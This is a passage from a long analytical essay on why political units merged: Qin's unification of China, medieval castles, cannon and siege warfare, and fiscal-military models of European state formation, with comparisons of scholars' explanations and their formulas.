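By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the seven states. It had advanced piece by piece, but in 236 BC King Zheng decided to destroy his rivals quickly. His adviser Li Si had warned that the rivals might recover and form another alliance if Qin moved slowly. By then Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half their land. The dates in the table are Hui's, and the other details come from Sima Qian.

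| State | Year of fall | How Qin took it |
|---|---|---|
| Han | 230 BC | Invaded and captured the king |
| Zhao | 228 BC | Bribed a courtier, whose accusations led the king to execute his best general, then took the capital |
| Wei | 225 BC | Diverted river water against the capital until its walls collapsed after three months |
| Chu | 223 BC | Failed with a reported 200,000 men, then succeeded with a reported 600,000 |
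| Yan | 222 BC | Took the capital in 226 BC and pursued the king to the northeast |
| Qi | 221 BC | Bribed the chief minister, and the king surrendered almost without a fight |

King Zheng took the title of First Emperor. He extended Qin's prefectures and counties to the whole country and collected and melted down the weapons of the conquered states. But he kept drafting men for new wars on the northern and southern frontiers and for enormous building projects. He died in 210 BC. The next year, according to Sima Qian, rain delayed 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post, and they rebelled because the penalty for lateness was death. Revolts spread, members of the old royal families reclaimed their kingdoms, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

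The rebel general Xiang Yu then divided the empire among eighteen kings. One of them, Liu Bang, defeated him in 202 BC and founded the Han dynasty. At first the Han governed only the west through appointed officials and left most of the east to kings. After seven of these kings rebelled in 154 BC, the court took over governing their lands. In Hui's view, the administration Qin left behind made the empire much easier to rebuild.

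### How much weapons explain

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, attribute the unification partly to weapons. They say fortifications were almost impregnable when the Warring States period began in 475 BC, but by its end battering rams, catapults and rolling towers could overcome the strongest, and permanent armies could hold what they captured. Their source for the siege engines is Andreski's book, which also set out the general rule linking attack to the concentration of power, so the siege engine evidence isn't independent support for that rule.

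Records of particular sieges give weaker support. Zhao's capital, Handan, held out against Qin from 259 to 257 BC, until armies from Wei and Chu relieved it. Qin took Wei's capital by flooding it, and bribery contributed to the fall of Zhao and Qi. Defenders were also improving their methods, and the crossbow was at least as useful to them as to attackers. The followers of the philosopher Mozi specialized in protecting towns, and their manuals explain how to counter ladders, rams and tunnels.

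By 230 BC Qin was stronger than all its rivals combined, so the speed of its last conquests is poor evidence that attack had become easy. Fearon's test judges the balance between attack and defense from wars between roughly equal opponents. Qin's earlier war with Zhao is a better guide, because Zhao was still strong. The two armies faced each other for about two years before Qin won at Changping, which suggests that defense was still effective.

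The timing is also hard to explain by changes in weapons. If Han Fei's figures are even roughly right, dozens of states disappeared while nobles still fought from chariots, long before mass infantry and the crossbow. Between 221 and 202 BC, China went from one ruler to about nineteen and back to one without any important change in weapons.

All seven states had crossbows, infantry and siege equipment, so these cannot explain why Qin in particular won. They could also explain why any state won, if they made conquest easier for everyone, but the states fought with them for more than a century before one came close to conquering the rest. The weapons may have mattered more by giving larger states an advantage. A state that could feed and equip several hundred thousand men could wear down a small neighbor, however strong the neighbor's walls were.

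### Hui's explanation

Hui developed her explanation in the 2004 article and a 2005 book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*. She begins with balancing by other states and the growing burden of expansion, two obstacles that many theorists expect to stop a conqueror. Both held back would-be conquerors in China for more than three centuries. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, Jin checked Chu again in 632 BC, and Qi twice defeated Wei in the fourth century. When Qi became too strong, an alliance crushed it in 284 BC.

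She argues that Qin overcame these obstacles by combining internal reform with ruthless diplomacy. By her count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power between 656 and 357 BC (7%). After Shang Yang's reforms began, it started 51 of the 95 such wars between 356 and 221 BC (54%). It won 47 of those 51. To deal with distance, Qin took nearby land first and used each conquest as a base for the next, so its armies lost less strength on the march.

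The other states rarely combined against Qin. They formed only eight alliances in response to its 51 wars, and Qin defeated or broke up five of them. In 27 of the 95 wars over the same period, the other six states attacked each other. Zhang Yi, a diplomat in Qin's service, told its king that an alliance of the six was impracticable because "even blood brothers fight over money." The states also had trouble judging which rival to fear. For decades Qi seemed a greater threat than Qin, and Qin encouraged the alliance that ruined Qi.

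Qin's deceit made it even harder for other states to balance against it. In 341 BC a Qin general invited his Wei counterpart to peace talks and seized him. In 312 BC Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometer) to abandon its alliance with Qi, then handed over only six. Chu attacked in anger and lost badly. In 247 BC an allied army under a single Wei commander drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumor that the commander wanted the throne, and the king dismissed him. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after this dismissal. Qin also killed captured soldiers in large numbers, which made it harder for defeated states to rebuild their armies.

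Hui argues that in Europe the first states to seek dominance weakened themselves. From 1494 France and the Habsburgs fought over Italy with mercenaries, whom they paid by borrowing and selling public offices. Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late, lenders took control of future taxes, and men who had bought their offices kept much of the revenue. Neither side could fund new conquests from earlier ones. European rulers also seldom broke diplomatic norms as openly as Qin did or massacred defeated armies. Revolutionary France introduced conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit. Napoleon came close to dominating the continent, but by then these methods alarmed all the other European states at once.

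Hui's account explains both why Qin won and why it started winning when it did, while weapons alone cannot explain both. It is harder to say how much each part of her explanation contributed, because bribing a court to remove a general helped only if Qin's army could then beat his successor. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that other states had similar reforms, including conscription and land registration. Hui agrees but replies that Qin's reforms went further and that most of the other states were too weak to catch up by the time they recognized the danger.

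### Zhao and the pressure of war

In *The Confucian-Legalist State* (2015), the sociologist Dingxin Zhao gives war a larger role. He argues that frequent but inconclusive wars forced states to become more efficient at raising men and grain, until military competition dominated every other source of power, including merchants and the old nobility. This led to absolute rule within each state and eventually to a single empire. The Han dynasty made the system last by adding Confucianism, as a moral justification, to the coercive methods it had inherited from Qin.

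In her review of *The Confucian-Legalist State*, Hui argues that Zhao's explanation of the unification is close to her own, although he criticizes hers at length. They disagree mainly about how open the outcome was. Zhao thinks China was heading toward a bureaucratic empire and doubts that its states resembled Europe's, since they had no norm against annexation. Hui replies that Europe's great powers often ignored theirs. Zhao also denies that Qi was ever Qin's equal, because Qin started far more wars and killed far more soldiers. Hui answers that those figures measure aggression, not strength, and Qi's defeat by a whole coalition suggests she is right on this point.

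If Zhao is right about the pressure of war, weapons that could not win wars quickly may have helped unite China in the long run, by giving states a reason to build the registers and counties that later let one of them absorb the rest. The simple rule that strong defense preserves small states does not account for this effect.

### Steppe and terrain

Ko and colleagues look for the cause outside China. Before 1800 every major invasion of China came from the north, while Europe faced enemies from several directions. Their model treats a continent as a line, on which each state chooses its capital, the size of its army and where to defend. An army's strength falls with the square of its distance from the capital. If two states share the line and the threat comes from one end, the state at that end has only half of the continent's revenue to pay for its defense, and it must also guard against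 the other state. A severe enough threat bankrupts it, whereas a single empire can draw on the whole continent's revenue. If threats come from both ends and armies lose strength quickly with distance, two states with separate capitals defend the line more cheaply than one.

The paper then tests whether nomadic attacks came before unification in Chinese history. Each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher probability of unification in the long run. At the historical average of 2.5 attacks per decade, the associated probability was 16 to 21 points higher than with no attacks. A rich, united China may also have attracted more raids, which would produce the same association. The paper argues that cold and drought drove many of the attacks, so their timing was largely independent of Chinese politics.

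The argument fits later reunifications better than Qin's unification. The Xiongnu formed their great confederation only around the time Qin fell, and four of the seven Warring States did not border the steppe. The nomads gave the Han dynasty a reason to keep the empire together, but there is little sign that the earlier states of Han, Wei or Qi gave in to Qin for protection from them.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues examine terrain. Their simulation divides the world into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from center to corner, and runs from 1000 BC to AD 1500 in five-year steps. Every hexagon starts as its own polity. Fertile hexagons fight more often, and the winner takes one hexagon from the loser. In any war, the chance that polity A wins is:

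A's output ÷ (A's output + B's output) × 1 ÷ (1 + obstacle)

The obstacle is 0 where terrain and climate pose no difficulty and 2 in very rugged country. If A produces 30 and B produces 10, A has a 75% chance of winning on an open plain. In very rugged country, A's chance falls to 25% and B's is about 8%. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, neither side gains land.

Across 30 runs of the simulation, China nearly always ended up under one state while Europe stayed divided. Territorial concentration is the chance that two random points in a region lie in the same state. In China it passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by AD 1500, while in Europe it was only about 0.2 at the end of the simulation. China has more mountains than Europe, but they surround a large fertile plain in the north, whereas Europe's mountains separate several fertile regions of similar size. With all obstacles removed,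 China still united first because its best farmland is more compact. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the simulation also treated all land as equally fertile.

This is strong evidence that China could have tended toward unity without any change in weapons, because the simulation has none. It does not explain the events of 221 BC. The simulated China unites centuries too late, and its empire can start from Qin's home region only when the model includes the effects of the steppe and of the region's easily worked soil. The simulated states also cannot form alliances. Hui's history shows that balancing against dominant powers worked in China for more than three hundred years, although the paper suggests that it was never workable there because weak states would sooner join a dominant northern power than resist it.

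### The cost of an even balance

Bressler and colleagues are less concerned with why Qin won than with whether people were better off afterward. Their model has two identical states, each of which decides what share of its resources to spend on arms and then whether to attack. Welfare is what remains after paying for arms and war. The offense-defense balance is a number, *m*, and an attacker's chance of victory is:

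*m* × attacker's arms ÷ (*m* × attacker's arms + defender's arms)

If *m* is one-third, the attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance. In the fullest version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each with a probability of 1 ÷ (*m* + 1) of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The following values come from these two formulas.

| *m* | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Chance of stalemate per operation | Average number of operations |
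|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 11 |
| 0.33 | 25% | 75% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 1.1 |

When *m* is low, each state can deter an attack with few arms, and both stay at peace. As *m* rises, deterrence requires more arms, until states can't afford enough to prevent war. Near *m* = 1, an extra soldier makes the most difference to the result, so states spend the most on arms, and wars are still fairly long. When *m* is very high, striking first matters more than having the larger army, so states spend less on arms. The war ends quickly, and the winner no longer needs to defend itself against the loser. Welfare is therefore highest when defense is very strong, second highest when offense is very strong, and lowest in between, unless war is so costly that even certain victory would be a loss.

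The paper presents the Warring States as an example of escape from the middle. In this account, improved siege engines and professional armies let Qin end centuries of costly rivalry in nine years of conquest, and prosperity followed under the Han dynasty.

The example fits the model only loosely. The model has two equal states and no alliances, while China had seven unequal states, and much of Qin's success came from preventing alliances. The balance in the model includes doctrine and other non-technological factors, but it is the same for both sides, whereas Qin's reforms gave Qin a lead. In the model, the winner also stops paying for arms once its rival is gone, but the First Emperor sent armies against the Xiongnu and into the far south within a few years of his victory. The conscripts who began the revolt of 209 BC were on their way to guard his frontier.

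## Castles, and the cannon that broke them

A medieval castle was the fortified home of a lord, with a wall, a ditch and usually a strong tower, the keep, for a last stand. Kings and nobles built thousands of them across western Europe between the tenth and fifteenth centuries, at first mostly of earth and timber and later of stone. Many belonged to lords who owed a king obedience but could refuse it from behind their walls. A lord with his own castle, land, soldiers and court of law effectively ruled a polity.

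Castles spread as the Carolingian empire broke up. Charlemagne and his successors had governed most of western Europe through appointed counts. In the ninth century his descendants fought each other over their inheritance while Vikings raided along the rivers, and around 900 Magyar horsemen began to attack from the Hungarian plain. Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *Castles*, point out that a royal army could not be everywhere at once, so defense fell to whoever was nearby. Counts made their offices hereditary. By the eleventh century, men with a single castle were judging, taxing and fighting on their own authority in much of France, and the king was hardly stronger than several of his nominal vassals.

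Castles made this process hard to reverse, but they did not start it. Charlemagne's grandsons had already divided the empire among themselves in 843, before most castles existed.

### How a small garrison could defy a king

An attacker could climb a castle's walls, dig under them, batter them with stone-throwing engines, or wait. Many men died in assaults, and digging was impossible on rock or wet ground, so hunger usually decided long sieges. The garrison had the advantage because it had fewer men to feed. At a kilogram of grain a day, thirty men need about eleven tonnes for a year, and an army of 3,000 eats that much in under four days. The besiegers soon stripped the countryside around them, and disease spread in their camps. Many vassals also owed the king only about forty days of unpaid service a year, after which he had to pay them or let them leave.

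A castle therefore only had to hold out until the besieger ran short of food, money or men. Pierre Dubois, a French lawyer, wrote in the early fourteenth century that a castle could hardly be taken within a year, and that even a successful siege cost the king more than the conquest was worth. So, he added, commanders often accepted terms that were bad for the stronger side. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) quotes the passage to show how local powers could resist the central government. Dubois's complaint also matches one of Gilpin's tests for a superior defense.

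An invader could not safely march past a castle, either, because horsemen based there could raid the army's supplies and control the land for miles around. This made castles as useful for conquest as for resistance. After 1066 a few thousand Normans held down perhaps two million English people, largely by building castles. In Wales, Edward I spent about £80,000 on castles during and after his conquest of 1277–1283, several of them on the coast, where ships could supply them. When the Welsh rebelled in 1294 they captured Caernarfon, whose walls were unfinished, but a garrison of about 37 men held Harlech until the revolt collapsed.

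Strong defenses thus helped one polity absorb another, because the conqueror could hold what he took with very few men. In terms of Boulding's gradient, this left him more strength for the next campaign. Castles could divide a country or unite it, depending largely on who owned them.

Desierto and Koyama argue that castles enlarged realms even when barons owned them. In their model, a king invites barons into a coalition one at a time. A baron who joins lets the king use his resources and receives a share of the realm. No court can force the king to keep the bargain, and he may later cut one baron's share to win over another. The injured baron can rebel, but he can withdraw only what he can defend, which is the value of his castle and whatever it protects. Suppose the king gains 10 by cheating. He still comes out ahead if the baron can withdraw only 5. But if the baron can withdraw 20, the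 king would lose more than he gained, so he keeps his word, and other barons, who can foresee this, join without a fight. Valuable castles therefore produce large realms with few rebellions.

The logic is sound, but the historical support is thinner. Desierto and Koyama note that England had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones by 1154, and take this as a sign that castles held the kingdom together. But 1154 came at the end of nearly twenty years of civil war, in which barons had built castles without permission and used them against the crown. Their other example is Henry II's rule over much of France, where lords in Gascony accepted him as overlord, but Henry had acquired his claim to Gascony by marrying its heiress, Eleanor of Aquitaine. Even if the model is right, the large realm it describes is an alliance of armed lords, which covers more territory than a single lordship but does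 not reduce the number of polities.

### Stirrups and foot soldiers

A well-known theory traces these armed lords to a smaller invention, the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that it reached the Franks in the early eighth century and let a rider hold a lance tight under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it without falling off. Such horsemen were expensive. White thought that Charles Martel, Charlemagne's grandfather, seized church land and granted it to them for their support, and that feudalism grew out of these grants.

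Historians have rejected nearly every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked it within a year, and Bernard Bachrach followed in 1970. Stirrups are rare in Frankish graves of Martel's time, and Martel had begun to take church land before the date White gave for his turn to cavalry. Riders did not commonly use the lance in the way White described until about 1100. Later work by Bachrach, which Desierto and Koyama cite, found that Carolingian armies relied heavily on part-time soldiers from the free population. The Byzantines and other peoples had stirrups but did not develop feudalism.

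Heavy cavalry dominated battles from the eleventh century to the early fourteenth, and its cost helped keep fighting in the hands of landowners. By Rogers's figures, a knight's horses, armor and weapons cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century. In the early fifteenth century, a crossbowman could equip himself for about a fortieth of that. Rogers calls the change between those dates the "infantry revolution." Flemish townsmen with pikes and clubs beat French knights at Courtrai in 1302. Their army came from a single county but was larger than the French king's. The Swiss won in open country at Laupen in 1339, and English archers and dismounted knights destroyed a much larger French force at Crécy in 1346.

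These weapons were cheap and many people had them, so they often helped small polities against large ones. They also worried rulers. Charles VI of France gave up a plan to train all his subjects with the bow because, a chronicler wrote, the assembled archers "would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles." But infantry could not knock down walls. Even after his victory at Crécy, Edward III needed eleven months to take the town of Calais.

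### From noisy guns to siege trains

Guns appear in European pictures from 1326, about a century before they changed sieges. The early ones were small and cheap. In 1353 a gun that probably weighed forty pounds cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald, a kind of giant crossbow. At Berwick in 1333 English guns wrecked houses and churches, but the town held out until its food ran low. Gunmakers responded by building larger guns, called bombards. One Austrian bombard of about 1420 threw a stone ball 80 centimeters wide that weighed over 1,500 pounds, but most walls still withstood such guns.

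According to Rogers, several improvements between 1400 and 1430 made cannon effective against castle walls, and the most important was a longer barrel. The barrel of a large bombard grew from about 1 to 1.5 times the diameter of its ball in 1400 to at least three times the diameter by 1430. The expanding gas pushed the ball for longer, so it left the gun faster, and a ball that flies twice as fast hits with four times the energy. A longer barrel also sped up loading, because crews no longer had to seal the ball in place with wet mud and straw and let it dry. One gunner who managed three shots in a day, each at a different target, had to make a pilgrimage to Rome because people thought only the devil could have helped him.

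Smiths could now make long barrels by hammering hot iron hoops around a tube of iron staves, as a cooper makes a cask. Adding limestone to the furnace produced more iron from the same ore, and the price of cannon fell by about a third. Powder makers had sifted the three ingredients of gunpowder together dry, but the ingredients tended to separate in transport. From about 1410 the makers mixed them wet and dried the paste into grains. Fire spread quickly through the gaps between the grains, and some gunners thought the new powder was three times as strong as the old.

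Between the 1450s and 1470s, guns became easier to move. Founders cast smaller bronze cannon with trunnions, short pins on each side of the barrel that rest on the carriage and let the crew tilt the gun. Two-wheeled carriages became standard, and iron balls replaced stone ones. An iron ball weighs almost three times as much as a stone ball of the same size, so a smaller gun could do the same damage.

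The effect shows in the length of sieges. The figures for France are from Rogers.

| Siege | Besieger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cherbourg, 1418 | English | 7 months |
| Rouen, 1418–1419 | English | nearly 6 months |
| Melun, 1420 | English | 18 weeks |
| Meaux, 1421 | English | 7 months |
| Harfleur, 1440 | English | over 3 months |
| Harfleur, 1449 | French | 17 days |
| Bayeux, 1450 | French | 16 days |
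| Blaye, 1451 | French | 5 days of bombardment |
| Constantinople, 1453 | Ottoman | 53 days |

Hunger forced the defenders to surrender in the first four sieges, even at Rouen, where the English had many large bombards. The later French sieges were part of Charles VII's recovery of Normandy and Guienne, the region around Bordeaux, from the English. His artillery officers, the brothers Jean and Gaspard Bureau, dug trenches toward the walls at night and had guns firing by dawn. An English document lists a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450, including several that had earlier held out for months.

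Guns were not the only reason for this collapse. The English government was nearly bankrupt and sent little help, and in Rouen the townspeople rose against the garrison and let the French in. But at Harfleur, the same walls that lasted over three months in 1440 lasted 17 days in 1449. The comparison is imperfect because the English attacked with a weaker siege train in 1440, but it does show the difference that a good one made.

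At Constantinople, the cannon of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II broke down parts of the land walls, which had kept out armies for a thousand years. The defenders filled the gaps at night with earth and timber, and the city fell only when Mehmed's infantry stormed it. His army outnumbered theirs perhaps ten to one. The siege ended a Byzantine empire that had been shrinking for centuries and by then consisted of little more than the city and part of southern Greece.

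When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 to claim the kingdom of Naples, he brought mobile bronze guns that fired iron shot. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the French guns did in hours what had taken days in Italy. Sieges had once been so slow, he explained, that a ruler could hardly lose his state, but now "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it." The guns made the kingdom easy to take, and Charles entered Naples in February 1495, about six months after crossing the Alps. But he could not keep it against a coalition that also had guns. Within weeks of his arrival, Venice, Milan, the pope, Spain and the German emperor had formed a league against him, and by the end of 1496 his garrisons in Naples had surrendered.

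### Rogers's artillery revolution

Rogers calls the change of the 1420s to 1440s an "artillery revolution" because it reversed a centuries-old defensive advantage. He describes a cycle in which large states, which could afford siege trains, used them to subdue their outlying provinces or seize those of weaker neighbors. The extra taxes then paid for more guns and larger armies. He cites an estimate that western Europe's central governments doubled their real tax revenue per head between 1450 and 1500. He also thinks that battles became more frequent, because defenders could no longer rely on walls and had to win in the field. This further favored rulers who could pay a standing army, as Charles VII did from 1445.

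Some historians deny that cannon ever changed the balance between attackers and fortifications. Rogers replies that they are judging cannon by the sixteenth century, when low, thick bastioned fortresses had restored the defenders' advantage. People who saw the guns at work thought the balance had changed. The Italian architect Francesco di Giorgio Martini wrote that anyone who could balance defense against attack "would be more a god than a human being." On sieges in France, the evidence favors Rogers. The chroniclers he cites report how each siege ended, and they mention hunger in the 1410s but increasingly mention broken walls from about 1423.

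His political examples are less convincing. Spain's conquest of the Muslim kingdom of Granada took ten years (1482–1492) and used a siege train of some 180 guns. Many smaller towns fell quickly, but Spain took the three most important places, Málaga, Baza and Granada itself, by the older method of long blockade.

### Inside the realm

The argument that guns made states larger has two parts, one about internal consolidation and one about external. The internal part is that only the crown could afford a siege train, so rebellious lords were no longer safe in their castles. France fits this argument well. In 1442 the royal government spent more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, lances, arrows and other traditional equipment. When most of the great princes rebelled against Louis XI in 1465, he moved against them with an artillery train that needed 1,200 horses, and his guns took the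 castle at Gannat, near Vichy, in a single day. The number of royal gunners grew from 40 in 1469 to at least 275 by 1541.

The English crown had no such control over artillery, and the nobles had guns of their own. In 1464 Bamburgh became the first castle in England to fall to cannon, and in 1485 Henry VII won the throne without a siege. Desierto and Koyama counted the engagements in two English civil wars. In the war of 1215–1217 between the barons and the crown, 3 of 60 engagements were pitched battles (5%) and most of the rest were sieges. In the Wars of the Roses (1455–1487), 20 of 54 were pitched battles (37%).

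They see this as support for their model. Once castles lost their value, kings had less reason to keep their promises, and barons rebelled more often. That may be part of the explanation, though England also had a king who suffered a mental collapse, a lost war in France and two families with a claim to the throne. The comparison with France is more useful, because attack became easier in both countries but strengthened the king only where he had most of the guns. In England the same weapons made it easy to overthrow both a king and his successor.

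Some princes below the king could also afford siege trains. In Rogers's account, the strongest siege train of the 1430s belonged to the duke of Burgundy, who held much of his land as a vassal of the French king. The lord of a single castle could not afford one, but princes with rich towns to tax could, and for a time they grew stronger too.

### Between realms

The external part of the argument comes from the economic historian Richard Bean, whose *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) argued that the rising cost of effective force raised the smallest size at which a state could survive. This applies the fixed-cost argument for large polities to survival. If guns and paid infantry make it four times as expensive to keep out an enemy, a ruler needs four times the revenue, and any ruler with less must raise more, find a protector or lose his independence.

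Bean supports this with figures for royal revenue. In the High Middle Ages the English crown raised perhaps three or four times as much per head as the French crown, but by the early sixteenth century it raised only about a third more. The French crown closed most of the gap while it built up its artillery and standing army. In Spain the royal treasury's income grew more than 27-fold, from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504.

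These increases show that Bean's threshold depends on revenue, not territory. Much of the Spanish rise came after Isabella took back lands and rents that earlier rulers had given to nobles, which did not enlarge the kingdom. A small polity could also be rich, and before mass conscription it could buy soldiers as well as guns. Venice, for example, hired whole armies from outside its territory. A higher cost of military force would therefore eliminate poor polities first, whatever their size.

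The American sociologist Charles Tilly built this point into his account of European states, most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). His summary was that war made states and states made war. In his view, rulers created modern states unintentionally, while trying to win wars. They needed money, men and food, and had to bargain with their subjects or force them to provide these. To do this, they set up treasuries, tax offices and courts, which outlasted the wars and made larger ones possible.

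Tilly distinguished three paths. Where cities and credit were scarce, as in Russia, rulers relied on coercion and took men and grain through landlords. Where merchants were strong, as in Venice and the Dutch Republic, rulers borrowed and hired. Rulers in France and England had both a large population to draw on and cities to tax. As armies grew, this third kind of state won more often, and the others copied it or disappeared. Scholars have since tested the theory against counts of European states, with mixed results.

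Spruyt writes in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that the capacity to mobilize people for war and the capacity to raise revenue grew together, which doesn't establish which drove the other. Timing is also a problem for Tilly's theory. Europeans had fought almost constantly for centuries before 1500 without creating strong central governments, so war alone cannot be enough to produce them.

### When money decides wars

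In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Voth (2015) offer a solution to this puzzle. They argue that war builds states only when winning depends on money. In their model, each of two rulers decides how much of his country to bring under central taxation, which means buying off or crushing the local lords who collect taxes for themselves. He starts with the easiest districts, so each extra unit of revenue is harder to raise than the last. In a peaceful world, a ruler does best by raising revenue of 1 ÷ *c*, where *c* measures how divided the country is, so a country twice as divided raises half as much.

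War then breaks out with a certain probability. Both rulers spend their current revenue on it, and the winner takes the future revenue of both. With armies of equal size, the first ruler's chance of winning is:

(own revenue)^λ ÷ [(own revenue)^λ + (enemy's revenue)^λ]

Here λ measures how much money matters in war. If one ruler has twice the other's revenue, he wins 54% of the time when λ is 0.25, 67% when it is 1, and 89% when it is 3.

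The threat of war affects a ruler's plans in three ways. More revenue improves his chances of winning, which encourages him to centralize. But a war would consume this year's revenue, and defeat would hand next year's to the enemy, and both of these discourage him. When λ is low, the discouragement is stronger. Why fight your own nobles for taxes that a poorer neighbor may well capture? For two identical countries the model gives:

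revenue under threat of war = (1 ÷ *c*) × [1 + (probability of war ÷ 4) × (λ − 3)]

With an even chance of war and λ equal to 1, each ruler raises 25% less than he would in peace. This is the opposite of what Tilly predicted, and it may explain why so many medieval wars left governments weak.

When the countries differ, Gennaioli and Voth use a simpler version in which the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the difference in revenue. The best revenue is (1 − ¾ × probability of war) ÷ (*c* − λ × probability of war). The table applies this formula to two invented states, one cohesive (*c* = 1) and one divided (*c* = 1.2), again with an even chance of war. The values of λ are not comparable with those in the first version.

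| λ | Cohesive state's revenue, compared with peace | Divided state's revenue, compared with peace | Cohesive state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | −21% | 59% |
| 0.8 | +4% | −6% | 71% |
| 0.95 | +19% | +3% | 81% |

In the first row, war discourages both states from investing, and the weaker one has a fair chance of surviving. In the second, the cohesive state invests while the divided one cuts back. In the third, both invest, but the gap between them is even wider. If the divided state is also worse at turning money into victories, it may give up and reduce its efforts as λ rises.

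The model also predicts that when money has little effect on who wins a war, the poorer ruler attacks, because he has a reasonable chance of winning and much to gain. Such wars transfer revenue from large states to small ones and keep a region fragmented. When money decides who wins, the richer ruler attacks, and wars concentrate territory in larger states.

To test this, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 and compared the revenues of the two sides. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time (some battles were draws), and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and its chance of winning rose with its revenue advantage. Across the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of victory from about 55% to 63%. Differences in population had no consistent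 effect.

Tax records show the divergence that the model predicts. Between 1500 and 1780, the average tax per person rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days' urban wages in England but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman empire. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth, and by 1795 its neighbors had divided all of its territory among themselves. Gennaioli and Voth used each state's area, ethnic mix and the number of states that had existed on its territory in 1300 to classify it as cohesive or divided. They then asked how often the tax burden fell from one fifty-year period to the next.

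| | Before 1650 | After 1650 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive states | 0% | 12.5% |
| Divided states | 12.5% | 33% |

The evidence for this pattern is limited. Only 38 of the battles before 1650 had enough data for the main statistical test. The estimated effect of money was 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterward, but with so few early battles the difference is not reliable. The comparison of tax burdens also covers few states. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether correlations fit the theory, not identifying causes.

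The date is the more serious difficulty for cannon. Siege guns were breaking walls by the 1430s, but richer states had no clear advantage until two centuries later. By then states were also paying for standing armies, professional navies and elaborate fortresses. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* likewise suggests that, for society as a whole, the growing size and cost of armies may have mattered more than any one weapon. The battle data begin in 1500 and leave out sieges, so they cannot show whether guns gave richer rulers an earlier advantage against walls.

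The results support an advantage for rulers who could tax effectively, but they do not show that large states had an advantage as such. The study treats area as a source of division, and no state in its largest third raised high taxes per head. Some of the rulers who taxed effectively governed small countries. In 1700 the Dutch Republic, with about two million people, kept 176,000 soldiers and sailors, almost as many as England.

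### Kings who grew without cannon

Several of the most successful kingdoms had consolidated long before 1430. The kings of Wessex united England in the tenth century. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a blog post that quotes standard histories, attributes England's early unity to conquest. Danish invaders destroyed every other Anglo-Saxon dynasty, and the kings of Wessex then removed the Danish rulers. After 1066 William the Conqueror gave most of his followers scattered estates, which made it harder for any of them to build a rival state.

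Kings also gained ground against castles with the old methods. The historian R. Allen Brown found that between 1154 and 1214 the number of baronial castles in England fell from 225 to 179, while the number of royal ones rose from 49 to 93. In France, Philip Augustus took Normandy from King John in 1204 after a siege of about six months at Château Gaillard. Philip granted many castles to loyal lords on condition that they hand them back on request. Castile captured Córdoba in 1236 and Seville in 1248, which left Granada as the last Muslim kingdom in Spain.

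Regular taxes also came before good guns. The French crown made several taxes regular from 1360 to pay the ransom of King John II, whom the English had captured. The ransom was three million crowns, about twenty years of the English king's ordinary revenue. *Medieval Military Revolution* (2018) argues that changes in how kingdoms raised armies in this period created a "war state" and mattered more than the new infantry tactics. If so, the rulers who bought the great siege trains already had the tax systems to pay for them. Rogers's cycle of guns and taxes could still have operated, but guns did not start it.

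Marriage and inheritance explain many of the largest mergers of the fifteenth century. Isabella of Castile married Ferdinand of Aragon in 1469, which eventually brought both kingdoms under one couple. The French crown inherited Provence in 1481. Despite its excellent artillery, Burgundy broke up after Swiss and allied infantry killed its duke at Nancy in 1477. He left no son, and Louis XI seized the duchy itself. Most of the other Burgundian lands passed to the Habsburgs when the duke's daughter married into the family.

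Unions of this kind were not new, and they often broke up when a ruler divided his lands or died without an heir. Guns may have helped kings enforce a claim and hold what they inherited. Brittany is the clearest case. A French army with strong siege artillery took several Breton towns and defeated the duke in 1488. His daughter Anne succeeded him and married the Habsburg heir, Maximilian, by proxy. In 1491 the French besieged her in Rennes, and by the end of the year she had given up that marriage and married Charles VIII of France.

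## The bastioned fortress and the return of defense

Between about 1500 and 1530, Italian engineers developed a fortress that siege guns could not quickly break. It had low, thick walls backed with earth and a pointed bastion at each corner. Rulers elsewhere in Europe began to copy it in the 1530s, and it remained the usual way to protect an important town until the nineteenth century. Many historians call it the *trace italienne*, although nobody in the sixteenth century seems to have used the phrase. The British historian Geoffrey Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, could trace the phrase no further back than a book he published in 1972, and he now wants to drop it.

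### Earth, angles and a ditch

Medieval builders made walls high and thin to stop men with ladders. A gun that broke the base of such a wall brought down everything above it. The new walls were much lower, with a bank of earth several meters thick behind a facing of brick or stone. Cannonballs were still solid iron or stone and did not explode, and the earth absorbed them without cracking.

But a low wall is easier to climb. According to Devereaux (2021), in the military history blog series *Collections*, engineers solved this problem by designing the fortress so that muskets and light cannon could hit anyone who approached the wall or reached its foot.

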